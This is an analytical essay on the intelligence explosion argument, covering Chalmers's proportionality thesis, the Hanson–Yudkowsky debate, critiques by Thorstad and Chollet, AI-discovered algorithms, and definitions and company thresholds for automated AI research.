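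These numbers assume a scale, and Chalmers acknowledged that almost any conclusion about gains depends on which one is used. If his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for a rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one. For example, nobody can score above 100% on a test, so gains in test scores must shrink even if the systems taking it are improving faster than ever. Chalmers proposed restricting the argument to measures that fit people's ordinary sense of what is more intelligent. He also suggested treating δ as a ratio and defining AI++ as some fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times.

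### Evidence for proportionality

Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis was mostly informal. He thought that a 10% increase in the relevant abilities would probably bring intellectual breakthroughs, and that the next generation might therefore gain much more than 10%. He also compared Alan Turing with an average person. Their abilities differ fairly little on a scale that includes mice, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. Chalmers doubted that designers would get stuck at a point where every small change made a system worse. Intelligent systems can vary in a great many ways, and a designer who sees a better but quite different kind of system can build it directly, without building all the intermediate ones.

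The comparison with Turing supports the claim that ability matters for design, at least near the human level. It is weak evidence about the hundredth generation, when the easy improvements may have run out. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that such evidence is local, while the conclusion requires the thesis to hold throughout, and that Chalmers conflates design ability with intelligence. Chalmers had anticipated part of this, noting that the thesis has to hold only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence, perhaps a hundred. Even so, a hundred generations is a long way to extrapolate from the comparison with Turing.

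At a discussion in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience gave Chalmers a parody that tests the thesis well. A superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher at teaching. Since teachers can teach teachers, a superteacher could teach even better ones, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects one, and Chalmers suggested several reasons: we may not know how to teach a superteacher, a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the capacity of the human brain probably limits the process.

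A defender of Good's argument can say that AI design is different. A teacher has to work with the pupil's existing brain, while an AI developer can enlarge the network, run it on faster chips or change how it learns. This is a good reply, but it relies on facts about how people build AI. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone can't explain why one might succeed where the other fails.

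Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries focused on the proportionality thesis, because he thought his argument's success might depend largely on it. Researchers have since tried to measure how the returns to AI research change as the field advances, which is a more direct test of the thesis than comparing Turing with other people.

### Whether a machine can create something more intelligent than itself

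Some objections would rule out even a single step of self-improvement. Chalmers, in his reply, reports one that the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord drew from the theory of computation. Ordinary computers can do only what a Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows step-by-step rules, can do. Mathematicians have proved that there are problems no Turing machine can solve, and they can describe hypothetical machines that would solve them. Bringsjord argued that a Turing machine could never create one of these more powerful machines, so ordinary AI could never lead to AI++. He also argued that people belong to the more powerful class, so ordinary AI couldn't reach even the human level.

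Chalmers answered that a class of computation is far too broad to serve as a level of intelligence. If people are no more powerful than Turing machines, then mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein all belong to the same class. That class could also include systems far more intelligent than Einstein, and Bringsjord had given no reason to think otherwise. This defeats the first argument. Chalmers added that the mathematics only limits what a machine can create from its own resources and its digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no Turing machine could carry out, an AI system with access to them might build a device that uses them. He saw little reason to think that people are more powerful than Turing machines. If they are, some natural process is presumably responsible, and engineers might be able to use it too.

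*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) uses a different formal measure of intelligence to argue that, under certain assumptions, no system can design a system more intelligent than itself. The measure applies to idealised agents, and the result concerns a designer that knows certain things about the agent it has designed. People who train a neural network by grading its outputs know much less about what they have made, so the result may not apply to them. The result also leaves open whether several designers working together could produce something more intelligent than any of them.

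### Putting AI research in place of intelligence

Some people doubt that general intelligence exists, or that it can be compared between a person and a machine. Chalmers gave a second version of the argument for them, which replaces intelligence with any capacity G that is self-amplifying, meaning that systems with more of it can create systems with still more. His example was programming ability. The ability to do AI research is an even more natural choice, since AI research consists of improving AI systems.

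Write G(x) for a system's level of this ability, and G′(x) for the highest level of it in any system that x could create. The capacity is self-amplifying, starting from people, under two conditions:

- People can create a system better at it than they are, so that G′(people) > G(people).
- Among the systems that follow, G′ grows at least in proportion to G.

If the human level is 1 and people can create a system at 1.1, that system can create one at 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 or better, which can create one at 1.33, and so on. A hundredfold gain takes 49 generations at this rate, or about twelve years if each lasts three months. If each system were twice as good as its creator, the same gain would take seven generations, or 21 months. Both cases satisfy the two conditions, but only the faster one looks much like an explosion.

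This version answers the objection that intelligent systems need not be good designers, because it measures design ability from the start. But an explosion in G might not increase other abilities much. People care about AI's ability to do science, make weapons or bring about peace, and each of these would grow only if it were connected with G. Chalmers thought enough of them would probably be connected to make an explosion interesting. Since the loop needs only this one ability, it could also start with a system whose overall intelligence is well below a human's. That would make the equivalence premise unnecessary, though Chalmers found no clear example of such a system.

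Chalmers added a qualification that makes the argument easier to defend but brings design back into it. The conditions only need to hold for some type of system, such as a certain set of architectures, as long as each system of that type can create a better one of the same type. The argument therefore doesn't require knowing which design will work, but it does assume that a suitable family of designs exists and that people will build a system that belongs to it. Somebody could have good grounds for believing this without being able to name the family, but if they knew that current neural networks were outside it, they would have a good reason to expect no explosion until people built something else.

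### If either condition fails

Even if the method behind the first human-level AI were not extendible, companies could still make many copies of the system and run them quickly. Chalmers argued this point against McDermott with the example of a being that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project did with hundreds of geniuses in five years. He thought this being would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond a dog, even if its methods of thinking were no better than ours. It would have to work about 158 million times as fast as the whole project, so the example illustrates what speed could do in principle but doesn't show that such speed is likely.

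Chalmers didn't count speed alone as intelligence, so fast copies of an average person would not be AI+ by his definition. They could still speed up AI research a great deal, and they might find an extendible method that people had missed. If the extension premise is false, then, his argument no longer leads to superintelligence, but that would not rule out an intelligence explosion. The outcome would depend on how much a larger and faster workforce of ordinary ability can achieve.

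If the proportionality thesis failed instead, AI could pass the human level and then plateau. How far it got would depend on how quickly the gains shrank. In the table's halving pattern, AI ends only 20 points above its starting point, but if the gains shrank more slowly, it could get well into superintelligence. Better chips could still bring progress, but without the growing returns from better designers that Good had in mind.

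The thesis might also fail for AI research while holding for something else. For instance, AI systems could become extraordinary mathematicians but remain poor at choosing which experiments to run. Mathematics would then advance rapidly, but AI research would benefit only where it needed theorems. After the proofs of November 2026, Aaronson wrote that the week felt much as he had always imagined the beginning of a singularity, and that he hoped it would turn out to be a singularity only for hard mathematical problems.

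## The objection that the argument skips the engineering steps

Chalmers's argument requires a family of designs in which each system can create a better one, but he doesn't identify the family or explain how anyone would find the next design in it. Critics who say this skips the engineering raise different objections, and answering one may not answer the others. Some say the argument can't be checked without a mechanism. Thorstad accepts that an explosion is physically possible but thinks its defenders haven't met their burden of proof. Others doubt that a lack of intelligence is what limits progress.

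### A loop with no mechanism to check

In November 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson began a long argument in blog posts, which fill more than half of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI that improves itself very quickly.

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool. Companies use tools to make better tools, and occasionally the tools in a set improve one another unusually quickly. Hanson wrote that these bursts usually run out soon, and that only three in human history have greatly changed the growth rate of the world economy. UberTool believes it has found another such set of tools. It plans to spend millions of dollars using its tools to improve each other, keep the results to itself, and emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor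 that the company had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart's 1962 proposal to use computers to build a set of tools that would keep improving one another. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. A few years later Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. The tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at making tools. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped them, because a useful tool depends on thousands of small insights that accumulate among many builders and users. He asked why, if UberTool is implausible, a small team of self-improving AI minds is any more plausible.

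Engelbart's story suggests that having a mechanism would not settle the matter. He had one, along with a detailed and largely correct picture of the designs it would produce, but nobody could have worked out from his plans how much each tool would speed up the making of the next.

Yudkowsky replied with an account of that quantity. He compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which a number *k* gives the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If *k* is above 1 the reaction grows, and if it is below 1 the reaction dies out. His example of a weak loop was an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. Suppose it works on its own code and becomes 20% faster. Suppose also, generously, that the extra speed lets it find proportionately more improvements. The gains are then:

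20% + 4% + 0.8% + … = 25%

The compiler ends up a quarter faster and then stops improving. A program that can alter itself more deeply may also stall. EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, could revise even the rules it used to revise its rules. It won a war game championship without having played a human before, then ran out of useful changes.

Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's *k* was small because a word processor helps with typing but leaves the hard thinking to the writer. If typing is only a tenth as much of the work as Engelbart supposed, a tool expected to raise productivity by 20% raises it by only 2%. Engelbart's team also took most of its technology from outside. If a team produces only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% boost in its productivity increases that progress by only 0.5%. An AI that did the thinking itself would produce much more of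 the progress it uses.

Hanson was not persuaded. He wrote that feedback of this kind is everywhere in an economy. For example, cheaper transport lets firms specialise, and specialised firms improve transport. Many such loops run at once, and together they usually produce steady exponential growth. He also distrusted the method because it is easy to invent a new concept for a distant event, and he preferred concepts that had already proved useful for familiar ones. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have foreseen human intelligence that way before humans existed. Hanson conceded that an observer at the time might not have had enough evidence.

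Yudkowsky's view could still be checked, because in December 2008 he listed developments that it ruled out. One was an AI that its programmers push to roughly human level, then to the level of a very smart person, then somewhat beyond, without an explosion. Another was an economy of specialised AI systems, each able to replace people in a single field, that collectively improve one another. He added that even a smooth climb to average human ability, driven by researchers, would count against him to some degree. Frontier models have since improved in much that way, through successive company training runs, and they now outdo the best people in parts of mathematics. That is evidence against his picture of a machine that takes off on its own. He did better on specialisation, because the same general models now write code, prove theorems and hold conversations.

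In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009), Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute reviewed the mathematical models then available and found that even slightly increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. But these were mostly models of economies and technology. He reported "a notable lack of models" of Good's loop, in which smarter minds build still smarter ones. He thought modelling it might be the hardest problem in the field, since a modeller would apparently have to understand superhuman minds in general, or at least find a way to bound their abilities and growth rates.

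Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes that remark and agrees with it. His example of what a good model would provide is the first human-made chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942. With the control rod far enough out, *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. The count rose this slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late. If all of them had emerged immediately, the same *k* would have doubled the count every tenth of a second. Fermi could calculate in advance which layer of bricks would start the reaction because he understood uranium atoms. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody understands thinking well enough for a calculation like that, but he hopes people can still estimate whether *k* for AI is below 1, slightly above it or far above it.

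Yudkowsky matched each possibility with evidence for it. Many computing tasks need exponentially more computing power for each equal gain, which suggests a *k* below 1 and a "fizzle". The world economy, in which clever people reinvest their discoveries, has grown roughly exponentially, which suggests a *k* just above 1. In human evolution, large gains in ability did not require exponentially more selection, and no human has been able to reinvest discoveries in a bigger or faster brain. He took this to favour a *k* well above 1. He wanted every side to write down its curve of returns and state which past observations would refute it.

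One of the argument's main defenders thus accepted that a model was missing. He wanted such a model to give a rate, as Fermi had calculated one for a nuclear chain reaction without predicting the path of any single neutron.

### The burden of proof

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) disputes the strong claim that the general intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above the human level. Ordinary exponential growth is often too slow for this. A thousandfold gain takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and 20 years with a doubling every two years. Defenders therefore tend to assume hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time, as in Solomonoff's model. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

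Thorstad holds that such an unusual claim starts with a low probability and so needs strong evidence, and he thinks several things count against it. Good ideas get harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. A single slow step can hold up a whole process. Technologies also approach physical limits, as transistors have now that they are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Finally, performance rises much more slowly than the resources behind it. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs.

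His most telling criticism concerns how Bostrom reached hyperbolic growth. Bostrom's starting point was a simple relation:

rate of growth in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by quality. Recalcitrance is the effort that one unit of improvement takes. Write *I* for intelligence and suppose that effort rises in step with it. If recalcitrance stays constant, *I* grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is ordinary exponential growth. To get more, Bostrom supposed that improvement becomes easier as the system gets smarter, so that recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*:

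d*I*/d*t* = *I* ÷ (1/*I*) = *I*²

Starting from *I* = 1, the solution is *I* = 1/(1 − *t*), which becomes infinite at *t* = 1. The argument then depends on whether recalcitrance really falls. Bostrom argued that a system which doubles in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort would show falling recalcitrance, and that this was roughly the historical rate for chips and software combined. Thorstad rightly answers that the effort was not constant. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to keep doubling the capacity of chips rose eighteenfold. A chip with twice the transistors also doesn't make a computer twice as intelligent. The history Bostrom used therefore points to rising recalcitrance. Bostrom also suggested that one clever software insight might lead straight to superintelligence. Thorstad is also right to reply that this merely restates the hope it is supposed to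 support.

The low starting probability is easier to dispute, because it depends on what one compares an intelligence explosion with. Hanson compared it with a start-up whose business plan forecasts slow sales followed by a sudden leap. Even if the founders showed that half of all possible models of demand predict billions in profit, investors would be right to consider how rarely a million dollars has turned into billions. Yudkowsky replied that a few companies do make the leap, so there is no general law against it. He preferred to compare AI with the origin of life and the arrival of human minds. Hanson saw no reason to prefer those comparisons to farming and industry. Both sets of comparisons contain so few cases that the starting probability depends more on which set one chooses than on any observation.

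Thorstad also argues against something more extreme than what many people now mean by an intelligence explosion. To illustrate bottlenecks, he supposes that engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the rest, so the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. A tenfold speedup of AI research is far from infinite, but it would fit three years of progress into less than four months. Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge.

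His evidence about performance depends on the choice of scale. Chess and Go players are rated on the Elo scale, where each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten. A program whose rating rises linearly is therefore improving its odds exponentially. Without a reason to prefer one scale, linear gains in rating can't show that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power.

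### Seven possible bottlenecks

Thorstad's point about slow steps had come up before. Sandberg had asked on an email list what would most limit how fast intelligence can amplify itself, and suggested seven candidates. The AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel replied in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore, 2011). They assumed an AI that could work in an AI laboratory and understand its own design. They deliberately argued from general considerations instead of from what they thought they knew about building such an AI. They counted a rise to between 100 and 1,000 times human ability as an explosion, even if it took a century.

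| Sandberg's candidates | Loosemore and Goertzel's answer |
|---|---|
| Economic growth; investment | A working human-level AI would attract so much money that earlier growth rates would stop mattering |
| Experiments | Laboratories are short of scientists, and better scientists find faster experiments |
| Software complexity | The AI could leave its software alone and move to faster hardware |
| Hardware | If the first AI needs a supercomputer, copying it will be slow at first, which delays the explosion without preventing it |
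| Bandwidth | AI systems can work on separate parts of the research without much communication |
| Light-speed delays | Signals in the brain are so slow that electronics could be a thousand times faster before this matters |

Later events have supported the answer about money. Salvaggio reports that Anthropic sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion when it prepared to sell shares to the public in November 2026, and no company yet has an AI that can do all of its research.

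The answer about software weakens the argument more than it seems to. If better software proves too hard and the AI has to wait for faster chips, the explosion is no longer driven by software, and each round of improvement takes as long as making new hardware.

Loosemore and Goertzel argued that companies complain that researchers are scarce and expensive, not that nature is too slow. They thought it would be an odd coincidence if science had reached the limits set by the supply of researchers and the speed of experiments at the same time. This is a fair reason to expect more researchers to speed up science somewhat, but it doesn't show by how much. The limit set by experiments could be close enough that ten times as many scientists would reach it. The two admitted that they had no solid basis for guessing where it was. Today's AI companies also differ from most laboratories because their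 experiments run on the same scarce chips as their AI workers.

### Whether intelligence is what limits progress

The AI researcher François Chollet went further in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, arguing that no intelligence is general. Mathematicians have proved that, averaged over all possible problems, no problem-solving method beats chance, and Chollet concluded that every intelligence is specialised for some set of problems and surroundings. He gave the example of a human brain in an octopus's body, which might not survive a few days. People with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world, which suggested to him that their surroundings limit them more than their brains do. He argued that civilisation as a whole, with its books, tools and institutions, solves the hard problems, and that it has long been improving itself without an intelligence explosion.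 He wrote that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI.

Yudkowsky answered him point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works. The theorem about all possible problems covers worlds without any pattern, he noted, and ours has plenty. He illustrated this with an old rule for predicting a coin of unknown bias. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule puts the probability of heads on the next toss at:

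(*M* + 1) ÷ (*M* + *N* + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, that comes to about two-thirds. The rule does no better than guessing if the coin is fair, but it will learn any bias the coin has. A person is more general still and would also notice if heads and tails alternated. One method can therefore be more general than another in every world that matters, even though no method is best in all conceivable worlds.

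The argument from clever people fails for a similar reason. Human brains differ far less from one another than from a chimpanzee's, and the cleverest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket did not show that rockets were impossible. Yudkowsky also cited AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself and in three days surpassed what human players had built up over centuries.

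Yudkowsky tested the claim that brains are no bottleneck by imagining AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but can't run any new experiments in physics or biology. He guessed that AI would then advance about fifty times as fast, so a year of progress would take about a week. He also guessed that giving today's researchers computers a thousand times faster would speed them up at most fivefold. Nobody has measured either figure. The disagreement is over how much of the extra thinking speed would be lost to other limits, since even Yudkowsky expected to lose 95% of it and Chollet would have to show that the loss is nearly total.

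One critic observed that science advances at a roughly steady pace however much effort goes into it. Yudkowsky broadly agreed that this was true of recent history, but he blamed human bureaucracy and offered little evidence for that explanation. If the pace stays steady because discoveries get harder, AI researchers will face the same problem.

*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a later sceptical essay, supports the idea that people are not the main constraint by citing an estimate that staff account for only 18% of the cost of training a leading model. Replacing them all with free AI would therefore save at most 18% of the budget. That limit applies if a company uses AI only to save on wages, but it could instead use AI to employ far more researchers than before. The essay guesses a hundred times as many. They would have to share the same chips for their experiments, and the author could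 imagine the pace of progress either doubling for several years or staying the same.

Salvaggio's objection is newer and more specific. He asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. Current AI agents are many copies of one trained model, and they usually depend on an outside signal to tell whether they have improved, such as a test, a timer or a person's rating. He quotes a technical paper's remark that "every improvement loop is a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment". When Claude rewrites training code to run faster, the timer is that signal, and people decided that speed was worth measuring. Salvaggio thinks something must also change the signal when it stops being useful, and that models can't yet do this well at every level of their own construction. He cites a test in which agents working on open research questions kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed.

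The boundary of the "self" matters less than he suggests. If people choose the goals and AI systems do nearly everything else, then the company is improving itself, and that process can speed up too. But he has found the gap in Yudkowsky's use of AlphaGo Zero. Yudkowsky saw no sharp line between learning Go and learning to do science. A program can learn from millions of games of Go because fixed rules determine who won each one, whereas a scientist often has to work out what would count as success.

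### Whether AI will find the next design

Defenders of the argument eventually have to say that the AI will find the next design, and critics tend to dislike this step most. It can mean that AI progresses faster by present methods or that it becomes a different kind of thing. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, separates these meanings in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* by comparing AI with a sports car that passes a bystander at 200 miles an hour. Automated research might produce a car that does 300, which would be an enormous change for anyone inside, though the bystander might hardly notice. Or the car might teach itself to fly, and its drivers could then explain what it had done but could not claim the work as theirs.

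The first doesn't require anyone to discover a new kind of AI. Ball reports an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that human researchers already make each company's models about four times as efficient every year, through many small changes to architecture and training. If AI tripled the pace of that work and the improvements got no harder to find, the yearly gain would be 4 × 4 × 4 = 64-fold. Sceptics doubt that improvements would stay as easy to find. They point out that each tenfold increase in computing power may only raise a model's reliability from 90% to 99%, and then to 99.9%.

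There is now good evidence that AI can find methods that nobody gave it. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system in which people supply a starting program and a second program that scores the results. A language model proposes changes to the code, the scoring program runs each version, and the system keeps promising versions to build on. The system, also called AlphaEvolve, found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best known method for that case had needed 49 since 1969. It also sped up part of the code used to train Gemini, the family of models it runs on, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve therefore helped improve the models it depends on, but a gain of this size implies a very small value of Yudkowsky's *k*, the average number of further improvements that each improvement leads to.

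The results of November 2026 are much deeper. One is OpenAI's proof about the exponent of matrix multiplication. People had spent decades lowering that exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected it to end at 2. Andreas Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI's models first found a method that reaches 9/4, or 2.25, and the proof came later. For grids with 10,000 rows, and ignoring constant factors, going from 2.37 to 2.25 cuts the number of operations to about a third. But huge constant factors made earlier record methods useless in practice, so the discovery needn't make neural networks cheaper to train.

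Aaronson's post about the same week describes a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Computer scientists had wanted a method that takes time proportional to the size of the network and makes no random choices. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published one and wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". They checked the work, simplified it and made it clearer.

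Results like these show that AI can do more than recombine methods people have already worked out, but people had supplied a great deal in each case. Users of Novikov and colleagues' system wrote the scoring program. Mathematicians had defined the exponent and agreed that it mattered. The spanning tree problem had a known target, because any algorithm needs at least enough time to read the network. Little was lost when an attempt failed, and proofs could be checked.

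A researcher choosing a direction for AI has much less information to work with. There may be fifty ideas and enough chips to test five of them properly. Each test can take months, and an improvement in a small model may vanish in a large one. If the result is disappointing, the cause may be the idea or the way the team carried it out. Worse, the team may be measuring the wrong thing, and it can't find that out from the scores.

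Much of AI design lies between these extremes. An AI system can train two small networks with the same computing power and see which one predicts text better, which is an automatic but imperfect check. Ball's faster car mostly needs this sort of search, so the discoveries in algorithms are fairly strong evidence that AI can help build it. They are weaker evidence for the flying car, where somebody has to notice that the usual scores no longer measure what matters. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* lists AI developing whole new architectures as one sign that far more thinking is about to go into AI research, but none of these discoveries is a new architecture.

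A system that only matched human researchers would find new architectures as rarely as they do. To cause an intelligence explosion, it would have to search much faster than people do or waste fewer attempts.

### Forecasting without a mechanism

People sometimes forecast a technology well without knowing how anyone will build it. The best chips had about 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. That is about 25 doublings in fifty years, which matches the doubling every two years that Moore's law describes, even though nobody in 1972 could have designed the 2022 chip.

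In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to past estimates of world population. The fit was close, and the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. When that day came, a little over eight billion people were alive. Thorstad cites the forecast as a warning against projecting rapid growth forward, since demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

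Both forecasts fitted the past well, so a good fit can't explain why only one of them held. Moore's law lasted because chip companies wanted the next doubling enough to keep paying for it, even as each doubling took more research. The population curve held only while larger populations grew faster, which stopped when people in one country after another began having fewer children. A forecaster who knew no demography could not have predicted this from the curve, because growth that will later level off may look just like growth that won't. Extending a trend without knowing its mechanism is reasonable when the people who sustain it are able to continue and have reason to, but risky when whatever produces the trend changes during the forecast period.

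Even a reliable trend may mislead a forecaster who uses it to predict something else. Yudkowsky recalls that in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computing power of a human brain and used the growth of computers to predict that AI would match it by about 2008. By then supercomputers had exceeded Moravec's forecast, but human-level AI had not appeared.

In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would replace the people whose research has produced past trends. This makes it hard to extrapolate from those trends, whether one expects an explosion or steady progress. Yudkowsky asked Hanson whether Moore's law would have kept to the same timetable if, from 1970 onwards, computers could have run researchers as able as humans, and each new generation of chips had run them faster. Hanson pointed to his own growth model, in which machines take over human work and the world economy's doubling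 time falls to months. Yudkowsky objected that the model did not include researchers who think faster than people. Fifty years of chip data can't settle whether faster researchers would have sped up Moore's law, because the chip designers' brains ran at the same speed throughout.

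## What a system able to do AI research would have to do

AI systems could take over some of the researchers' work long before they take over all of it. The phrase "able to do AI research" might therefore describe any of three imaginary systems:

- A coder writes all the code for experiments and training runs, but people choose which experiments to run.
- A project runner takes a question that people have picked, designs and runs the experiments, and interprets the results.
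- An expensive researcher does everything the human staff do, including picking the questions, but costs ten times as much as they do.

Only the expensive researcher could keep the loop going without people, and a company might not be able to afford it. The coder and the project runner still need people, but they could greatly speed up research. Researchers have proposed several definitions that treat these systems differently.

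### Definitions based on ability

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed the term PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement) for AI that could do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He chose this ability partly to avoid arguments about artificial general intelligence, since he thought something narrower could still transform the world. PASTA is still a demanding standard, because a system that can do AI research would meet it only if it could also do the work of chemistry, medicine, engineering and other fields.

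Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set a lower requirement in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, arguing that AI needs to automate only AI research, not everything. He described that job as reading the literature, thinking of ideas, running experiments to test them, interpreting the results and repeating, all of which people can do at a computer. A system that did this job wouldn't need laboratories or factories, but it would need to think of ideas, which neither the coder nor the project runner can do.

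Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, calls the same requirement ASARA, short for AI Systems for AI R&D Automation. Such a system could substitute for any remote research and development worker at the companies leading the field. The project runner does not qualify, because some of those workers choose the projects. The expensive researcher does, because the definition leaves out cost. But Eth and Davidson also argue that soon after ASARA arrives, companies will be able to run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Their growth model relies on that step, which requires a system that is cheap to run as well as able.

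Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) use the term ASARA more loosely in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, applying it to any system that can contribute meaningfully to developing frontier models. They broadened the definition to avoid leading their interviewees. All three imaginary systems meet it, and so do the coding agents that AI companies already use. Two people who agree that ASARA will arrive soon could therefore have very different systems in mind.

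*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, splits the ability to do AI research into stages. A superhuman coder does the coding for AI research as well as the best human coder, but faster, and cheaply enough for a company to run many copies. It doesn't have to choose experiments. A superhuman AI researcher does the whole job as well as the best human, again faster and cheaply. The last two stages are an AI researcher far better than any human and then superintelligence in every field. These stages are useful because they separate the execution of research from the judgement behind it and include cost from the start.

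In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and the later stages follow within the year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks real progress is several months ahead of this timetable. He bases that on an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, of how fast capabilities are improving at Anthropic. But a company can be ahead of the timetable on speed without having built the system that the scenario associates with that speed.

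### Thresholds at AI companies

AI companies have had to make these definitions precise enough to act on, because their safety policies call for stronger precautions once AI can automate research. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July gives two ways to reach that threshold.

One test is whether Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. A system that costs ten times as much as people would fail, but perhaps not for long. Forethought estimated that the efficiency of running language models was doubling about every six months. At that pace, the system would cost five times as much as people after six months, and the same as people after about twenty.

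The other is a speed test. Anthropic would have to observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate they would without significant help from AI. The rate must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than extra staff or chips, must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

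Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so the effective scale of training grows 9-fold (3 × 3). At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9). An earlier wording left some readers unsure whether Anthropic meant this or a doubling of researchers' productivity, and Anthropic clarified the point in April 2026. Productivity is easier to double than the rate of progress, because progress also depends on chips and the next improvement may be harder to find.

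The two tests gave different results on consecutive days in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 9 November Anthropic published its assessment of a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2. The company did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain, and the model did not seem close to replacing all the research staff. On 10 November Anthropic stated in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The statements are consistent because the first is about a single model and the second is about a trend. Anthropic thus expects AI to double the pace of progress while people still do work that the AI cannot.

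Each test has a practical weakness. A company can apply an ability test before the system has changed anything, but someone has to judge whether the system could do the job. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached an earlier version of the threshold, and admitted that the assessment was more subjective than it would have liked. A speed test relies on measured progress, but by the time anyone can test a fast-improving model, the research behind it is already finished. Anthropic's phrase "observe or expect" lets it act before progress is measured, but outsiders then have to trust its forecasts. Zinner notes that Anthropic had METR withhold some of those forecasts from publication.

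Even people who have seen much of the evidence disagree about the speed test. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not work on the review and saw only the public material, thinks Anthropic has crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

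OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also set thresholds for both what an AI can do and how much it speeds up AI progress. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, AI self-improvement reaches the "critical" level if an AI agent outperforms human research scientists, or if a generation's worth of model improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months. A lower level, "high", corresponds to giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework had one threshold for AI that could do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at comparable cost, and another for AI that had substantially accelerated AI progress.

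The table applies the definitions based on ability to the three imaginary systems.

| Definition | Coder | Project runner | Expensive researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASTA | no | no | only if it can do other sciences too |
| ASARA, as Eth and Davidson define it | no | no | yes |
| ASARA, as the interviewers define it | yes | yes | yes |
| Superhuman coder (*AI 2027*) | if fast and cheap | if fast and cheap | no, too costly |
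| Superhuman AI researcher (*AI 2027*) | no | no | no, too costly |
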